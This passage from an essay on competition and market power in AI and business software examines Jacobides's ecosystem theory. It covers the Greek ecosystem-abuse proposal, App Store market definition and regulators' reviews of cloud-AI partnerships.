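
*The 3 forces quietly dismantling the business model* (Jacobides and Puntoni, April 2026) comes closest to applying Jacobides's older theory to the suppliers of AI. It discusses companies such as Salesforce and SAP, which sell software subscriptions to other firms. Many customers stay because moving their data and changing their habits would be difficult. AI agents that write code have made rival products cheaper to build, and firms can now redesign their own workflows instead of accepting a standard one. The S&P software index fell by about 20% in February 2026.

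The way software companies charge is part of the problem. Suppose a call centre pays a software company £50 a month for each of its 1,000 employees, or £50,000 in total. If AI lets 400 people handle the same calls, the software company's monthly income falls to £20,000, even if its own product made the saving possible. It could charge for each resolved call instead, but that requires a reliable measure of results, which is much harder to find in law or healthcare.

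Jacobides and Puntoni expected competition to shift to new control points: the coordination of AI agents, privileged access to data, and a place in people's daily work. Cloud and model companies were already bundling tools that bypass some business software. This is the same bottleneck argument, but it is still undecided which part will be scarce. The evidence comes from two roundtables of business leaders, who did not expect subscription software to disappear and thought companies would resist relying on a single AI supplier.

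### The 2021 forecasts in late 2026

Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon had expected large technology firms to stay dominant by attracting newcomers as partners or buying them. By December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only Google belonged to the old Big Tech group, and no Big Tech company had bought Anthropic or OpenAI. The forecast was therefore at best half right about model building, because new firms did enter but two of them reached the top.

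They did so with Big Tech's money and computers. KubeDojo's *The Monopoly*, an unsigned online chronology, records that Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024 and became its main training partner. It also records that Microsoft and OpenAI moved from exclusivity towards a primary partnership in April 2026. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) cites a report in *The Information* that Anthropic expected to pay its cloud providers $100 billion for training models and $80 billion for running them by 2029, plus roughly 10% of some revenue. Anthropic can therefore take customers from Amazon's and Google's own models while adding to their data-centre income.

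The forecast looks stronger for that lower layer. In October 2026, *Fortune* reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Few newcomers could match it. But rivalry between the hyperscalers (companies that rent out very large data centres) can also drive spending on this scale, and they will earn little from it if they build more than customers will pay for.

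The leading Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a different route from the one that Candelon, Jacobides and colleagues predicted in 2021, when they expected China to race ahead through data and applications. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led this group in early December 2026, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, although the best of them remained some months behind the leading closed models. American companies also use these models. *The Record*, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), named Airbnb and DoorDash as examples from a congressional report. A customer that can run a good model on rented machines is less exposed to a price rise by OpenAI or Anthropic, but it still depends on access to those machines.

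### Contested or concentrating?

Farronato, Asoni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contested Ground* that the generative AI market is still open to competition. Three of them had advised technology firms on AI competition cases, including Microsoft over its partnership with OpenAI and its hiring of staff from the start-up Inflection. Farronato joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council after the team had collected its data. These ties are a reason to check the argument against other evidence, and much of what has happened since supports it. Two young companies lead the field alongside Google, open-weight models offer a cheaper alternative, and OpenAI has loosened its tie to Microsoft.

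In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra accept that competition between the leading developers is fierce, but expect the costs of the business to favour fewer and larger firms. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has. If training costs $1 billion, that is $100 for each of 10 million users but $10 for each of 100 million, so the larger firm can charge less or spend more on its next model. The same model also serves many different uses. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market could tip towards one or two developers, and that firms controlling several layers could favour their own products.

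Other writers emphasize the cloud more than Jacobides does. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to gain because AI increases demand for the computing they sell. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) accuses Big Tech of extending its exclusionary practices into AI. Jacobides shares some of these concerns but has not made either argument at length.

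Korinek and Vipra also expect rivalry today, so its presence can't settle the matter. It would be more informative to track how many developers are at the frontier as training costs rise. If new firms keep reaching it, or open-weight models stay only months behind, fixed costs are not closing the market. Korinek and Vipra are right if developers drop out and the survivors raise prices without losing customers.

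A company can easily change models while it uses them to draft text, but switching may be harder once an AI agent runs its accounts and holds years of its records. If companies still move their agents between suppliers at that stage, that would support *Contested Ground*. The key indicator of the cloud owners' power is the share of AI developers' revenue that goes on computing. If that share stays high while competition between developers eliminates their margins, the market for models could be thoroughly contested and most of the profit would still go to the owners of chips and data centres.

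## Competition law for ecosystems, from 2020 to 2026

If AI developers compete fiercely while cloud owners keep most of the profit, a regulator that examines only the market for models may find nothing wrong. In competition cases, regulators usually start by defining a relevant market, the set of products that buyers treat as substitutes, and then measure how much of it a firm holds. Jacobides has argued since 2020 that this method misses much of the power in business ecosystems. He developed the argument before generative AI, with phones, search engines and online marketplaces as examples, and made most of it with the competition lawyer Ioannis Lianos.

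### The 2020 proposals

In *Big Tech*, a July article for *Forbes*, Jacobides (2020) asked whether it was time for a "New Platform Deal". He wrote that governments had turned to technology companies for help during the pandemic, but that the mood was changing. The US Congress's questioning of four chief executives had revealed a lot of concern about their power, although regulations had yet to change.

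That December, Jacobides published a longer white paper with Bruncko and Langen, *Regulating Big Tech in Europe* (Evolution Ltd, 2020). They focused on Google, Apple and Facebook and expected Europe's planned rules to have a limited but not trivial effect on them. They wanted regulators to understand how each company makes money and how a rule would affect the firms that depend on that company. They also proposed principles on business models, and a level playing field for European, American and Chinese firms.

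The same rule can affect companies very differently depending on their business models. A cap on app-store commissions would directly cut Apple's income but barely affect Facebook, which earns its money from advertising. The call for a level playing field was harder to reconcile with the EU's plans, because rules for only the largest platforms would apply mostly to American companies. Jacobides, Bruncko and Langen also doubted that competition policy could fix the weakness of European technology, which they thought needed bolder strategies from industrial leaders.

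### What a relevant market leaves out

Jacobides and Lianos (2021) made the legal argument most fully in *Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice*. They argued that the field of competition is often the whole ecosystem, including its complementary products and the firms that make them. A relevant market includes only products that can substitute for one another, so analysis based on it can miss an orchestrator's power, which comes largely from complementary products.

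In a summary for ProMarket (2021), a publication on competition and regulation, they distinguished two kinds of ecosystem. A multi-product ecosystem is one company's own range, such as Apple's phones, watches and payment service, which together make customers reluctant to leave. In a multi-actor ecosystem, an orchestrator works with outside firms, as Apple does with app developers. Big Tech companies run both. Customers locked in by the product range attract developers, and the developers' apps give customers another reason to stay.

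Market share is also a poor measure of how tightly a complementor is locked in once it has joined. Jacobides and Lianos would therefore examine the ecosystem's architecture (who may do what), its governance (who sets and changes the rules) and its business model. Together these indicate where the bottlenecks are and whether the orchestrator has the means and the motive to exploit them.

Jacobides and Lianos suggested several ways competition could suffer. An orchestrator can impose poor terms on complementors, as they thought Apple did with its 30% commission and its ban on other payment systems inside apps. It can also impose poor terms on users, as when Google and Facebook offer a free service in exchange for data and users must accept the terms or go without. An orchestrator can use what it learns from customers' behaviour to enter a neighbouring market with an unfair advantage. Rival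 orchestrators can also share the gains between them, and Jacobides and Lianos cited the billions of dollars Google pays Apple each year for search traffic.

They called such problems "ecosystem failure", by analogy with market failure, and admitted that nobody yet had a theory of it. Jacobides, Cennamo and Gawer (2023) began to develop one. They argued that ecosystems solve some economic failures, such as firms not sharing knowledge or not agreeing on technical standards, but can then create new ones. This complicates the regulator's job, because a single platform rule may solve one problem and create another. For example, an app store's review process can keep out fraudulent apps but also delay a competitor's product.

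To show the limits of existing tools, Jacobides and Lianos imagined a world economy of three firms, Apple, Google and Amazon, each selling everything. They wrote that traditional measures would show no problem, which is only partly right. If each firm had a third of every market, the usual concentration index, the sum of squared market shares, would be about 3,333. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so an authority would probably stop two of the three from merging. But no single firm would clearly be dominant, so the law on abuse of dominance would place few limits on how each treated its suppliers and customers.

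### Rules in advance and cases afterwards

Jacobides and Lianos compared three ways to respond. One is for an authority to stretch existing law case by case, which keeps its analysis tied to market definition. Another is to prohibit certain practices in advance, as the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) does for large platforms it designates as "gatekeepers". They thought the DMA's reliance on absolute size left open what a company is a gatekeeper to and what makes it powerful.

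They preferred to combine legislation specifying in advance what firms may not do with a requirement that the authority build a case against a particular company. The authority would have to explain the ecosystem failure, establish an abuse and identify the practices responsible. Germany had already moved in this direction with a law on companies whose power spans several digital markets.

They also argued that courts had broadened competition law before. In the 1992 *Kodak* case, the US Supreme Court accepted that a firm could have power over the repair of its own machines even if it did not dominate their sale. Later cases dealt with network effects and with platforms that serve two groups of customers. These precedents support reform, but they also show that courts could address new kinds of power without abandoning the concept of the relevant market.

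### The Greek proposal

Greece nearly wrote the idea into law. Lianos chaired the committee that drafted a new Article 2A of the Greek Competition Act, and Jacobides was a member. Lianos also headed the authority that would have received the new power. Their article's detailed discussion of the Greek proposal is therefore partly a defence of their own work.

In its note for the OECD's *Competition Enforcement and Regulatory Alternatives* (2021), the Greek authority described the target as abuse of a "central position" in an ecosystem of "paramount importance". A firm could hold such a position without being dominant in any single market. The version the government published for consultation in August 2021 referred to an ecosystem's "structural importance for competition", according to DLA Piper's *Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021). The authority would judge this from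 the ecosystem's economic strength in Greece, its resources and data, and how much other firms needed it to reach the market. Companies could defend a practice by giving objective reasons for it.

The draft also included an exemption, under which an ecosystem would have no structural importance if users had at least four independent ecosystems to choose from. DLA Piper noted that the government had not explained why it chose four. The exemption would not have covered Apple, since most phone buyers choose between two systems. Under Jacobides's theory, the test also has a weakness, because four alternatives help a firm that has not yet chosen, but a complementor that has already invested in one of them may find the other three of little use. The exemption's effect would depend largely on how the authority interpreted the requirement that the alternatives be viable.

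Lianos's main example was tourism, which contributes about a quarter of Greek GDP. Business Daily's *The crucial battle over supervision of ecosystems* reported that he wanted to be able to act against platforms such as Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia if they mistreated hotels or landlords, even when the platforms were not dominant in a particular market and fell below the DMA's thresholds. The Greek tourism confederation supported the provision, but unnamed sources told Business Daily that the development ministry had deleted it from the bill.

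The ecosystem rule does not seem to have come back. Parliament passed the bill on 20 January 2022 (Hellenic Parliament, *Εκσυγχρονισµός του δικαίου ανταγωνισµού για την ψηφιακή εποχή*, "Modernisation of competition law for the digital age", 2022). Karagiannis (2024), in *The Modernisation of Greek Competition Law*, lists the most important changes, including a ban on inviting competitors to collude, and mentions no rule on ecosystems. Greece amended the act again in late 2025, but Bernitsas Law's *Key Amendments To Law 3959/2011, Including Modernization Of Greek Merger Control* (2025) highlights merger control, sanctions and digital tools.

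The idea remained in use in Greek merger control. The Greek competition authority reviewed the food-delivery company Delivery Hero's purchase of four Greek businesses, a review that the legal directory Chambers describes as the authority's first "ecosystem case".

### Apple's app developers under both methods

Suppose 30 of every 100 phone owners have an iPhone and the other 70 have Android phones. A developer sells a £10 subscription to both groups. Apple takes 30% of each subscription sold on an iPhone, leaving the developer £7. An authority that treats all smartphones as one market would give Apple a 30% share, which is normally too little for dominance.

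The authority could instead use the standard test for the boundary of a market, which is whether customers would leave after a small price rise. If Apple raises its commission from 30% to 33%, the developer receives £6.70 from each £10 sale instead of £7. A developer that left the iPhone would lose the £6.70 to avoid losing 30p, because few iPhone owners would buy a new phone to keep one subscription. The developer therefore stays, so selling apps to iPhone owners counts as a market of its own. Apple has 100% of that market if it allows no other app store.

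Courts and regulators have also disagreed about how broadly to define the market. In the games company Epic's case against Apple, a US court in 2021 defined the market as mobile game transactions and found that Epic had not proved Apple was a monopolist. The European Commission defined the market more narrowly in 2024, when it fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for stopping music apps from telling iPhone owners about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere.

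For the other method, Jacobides (2021), in *What Drives and Defines Digital Platform Power?*, proposed five questions, and he used Apple's app ecosystem as the illustration. The answers below are inferences from how the App Store works:

1. Does the platform have exclusive access to many consumers? Largely yes, because most people carry one phone.
2. Is it hard for users to switch or to use several platforms? Yes for phone owners. Developers can publish on both systems, but an Android sale does not replace an iPhone one.
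3. Can the platform replace sellers without much harm? Apple can replace most developers, though not the makers of a few very popular apps.
4. Do network effects force sellers to be on several platforms? Yes for something like a messaging app, which is worth little if half of a user's friends can't install it.
5. Does the existing base of buyers and sellers keep rivals out? Yes. A new phone system needs apps to attract owners, and owners to attract apps.

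The authority would then look for an abuse. If an independent music service charges £10 through the App Store, it keeps £7, while Apple's own music service keeps the whole £10. Apple therefore has a motive to stop the rival from sending customers to a cheaper website.

For Apple, the two methods reach much the same conclusion if the authority picks the narrow market. The ecosystem method better explains why developers can't leave, but most of that explanation also fits inside the market test. The ecosystem method would matter more for a company like Airbnb in Lianos's example, which might have power across several activities without dominating any market that an authority could plausibly define.

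The five questions also treat sellers one at a time. *Counter-orchestration in Platform Ecosystems* examines how complementors forced Apple to change its rules. Developers whom Apple could easily replace individually may have power when they act together.

### The legal objections

In *Ecosystems in Competition Law*, Yoo (2025), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, asks what the concept of an ecosystem adds to existing law. Yoo points out that the law already covers aftermarkets (such as repairs for a machine), bundles of products, and vertical integration. The EU's 2024 guidelines on market definition mostly analyse ecosystems as aftermarkets or bundles. They add factors such as network effects and switching costs but do not explain how to weigh them. Network effects can fade as a platform grows, and they matter less if customers use several platforms at once. Yoo adds that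 research generally finds vertical integration neutral or good for consumers, or at worst mixed in its effects.

The best reply is that an orchestrator controls firms it does not own. A company that buys its supplier bears the supplier's losses, so it has a reason not to squeeze too hard. Apple bears only part of a developer's losses, so the evidence on vertical integration may not apply to ecosystems. Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt (2026), in *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, draw on research on global supply chains to describe how this control works through contracts, legal mechanisms and technology. They conclude that private rules alone may let leading firms take a disproportionate share of what everyone's innovation produces, and that public governance is needed. Jacobides did not co-write the paper, and his own writing puts more weight on business models and on how a rule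 would affect the rest of the ecosystem.

Yoo's more serious objection is that a company may hold a central position because it built the best product, and a law that starts from the company's importance may treat the result of good work as evidence of harm. A project that costs £40 million and has an even chance of earning £100 million has an expected profit of £10 million. If success would also bring £30 million in penalties and lost income, the project has an expected loss of £5 million, and the company won't start it.

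But the Greek draft required abuse as well as importance, and it let the company justify its conduct. That answers the charge that liability would rest on size. The deterrent remains, though, because a company that can't tell in advance which practices count as abuse still has to allow for the £30 million.

Yoo uses Google's Android as an example. Samsung gave up on its own phone operating system, and Huawei needed more than a decade to launch one, which suggests to him that Google had solved hard technical problems. The obstacle could equally have been attracting app developers. A competition authority would need to know which mattered more before deciding whether Android's position reflected merit, lock-in or both.

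Others doubt that EU law contains an ecosystem theory. *Do Ecosystems Exist in EU Competition Law?* questions whether the popular word has a distinctive analytical framework behind it, and *Ecosystems and competition law* concedes that a theory is "still in the making". Policy reports also differ in how often they use the word. Lianos (2026), in *Ecosystem Competition*, counted its uses in five reports from 2019 and 2020 and found 421 in the report for the BRICS countries, which he co-wrote, and 15 in the British government's Furman report.

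Merger decisions are the strongest evidence that the idea has some legal effect. In 2023 the European Commission blocked Booking, which is strong in hotel reservations, from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli. Compass Lexecon (2024), an economic consultancy, counts this as an ecosystem case. Copenhagen Economics' *Digital ecosystem mergers* notes that such cases concern the assets a company accumulates more than any particular practice, such as refusing to supply a rival. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had cleared the same deal, so the approach does not yet give companies much certainty.

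### Applying the approach to AI

Jacobides did most of his work on competition law before generative AI, and it contains no detailed plan for AI partnerships or cloud computing. He and Lianos did warn in ProMarket that AI could help orchestrators enter neighbouring markets. Any other application of this work to AI or cloud computing is an inference from the general theory.

The five questions give different answers for different AI companies:

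| Question | Small AI firm on one cloud | Leading model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cloud owner control access to its customers? | Often, if it sells through the cloud's marketplace | No, it also sells directly |
| Is it hard to move? | Yes, if its software relies on that cloud's tools | Partly, because of long contracts and specialised chips |
| Can the cloud owner easily replace it? | Usually | No |
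| Do network effects force it to be on several clouds? | Weakly | Weakly |
| Do rivals to the cloud owner face high barriers? | Yes | Yes |

The small firm's position is closer to that of an app developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have more bargaining power, although both need computing power on a scale few companies can supply. The Greek exemption would also treat the layers differently. Users of AI models can probably find four independent alternatives if they count Chinese open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market, and whether a fourth provider is a viable alternative depends on what the customer needs.

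Jacobides's theory suggests that businesses should be able to move their data, and the records their AI agents have built up, to another supplier, and that tools should work across clouds. It also suggests that regulators should review a firm's acquisitions as a series, since large firms can renew their position through many small purchases. In reviewing partnerships, regulators who applied the theory would consider exclusivity and dependence on computing as well as formal control.

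Authorities have mostly asked whether one company controls another. In 2024 the CMA decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation. It reached the same decision on Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of staff from the start-up Inflection as a merger, but cleared it. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff came closer to an ecosystem analysis in January 2025. They warned that AI partnerships could limit other firms' access to computing and talent, make switching harder and give cloud owners sensitive information. Their study did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

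Authorities have gone further on cloud computing, using tools they already had. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry found that competition was not working well and recommended investigating Amazon and Microsoft under the UK's new digital markets law. That November, the European Commission began to examine whether their cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the DMA even though they did not meet its size thresholds. This partly answers Jacobides and Lianos's complaint about absolute size. The EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to make switching easier since September 2025, and it bans switching charges from January 2027.

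There is a reasonable case for not going further too soon. Yoo argues that firms unhappy with an incumbent have a reason to fund a new rival, and that forcing the incumbent to give them access removes that reason. For example, if regulators had made OpenAI supply its models to every cloud owner on fixed terms in 2023, Amazon and Google might have had less reason to invest billions in Anthropic. A ban on partnerships between cloud owners and AI developers could have done even more damage by cutting off the money and computing power that let Anthropic become a leading developer.

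Rules on switching carry less of this risk, because cloud owners can still fund new developers, and those developers can change supplier more easily later. Exclusive contracts are harder to judge. A cloud owner might not risk billions on an unproven company unless it gets something its competitors don't, but exclusivity keeps the developer's models from other clouds' customers. A time limit on exclusivity would preserve some of the incentive to invest. Microsoft and OpenAI have already loosened their exclusive arrangement without being ordered to.
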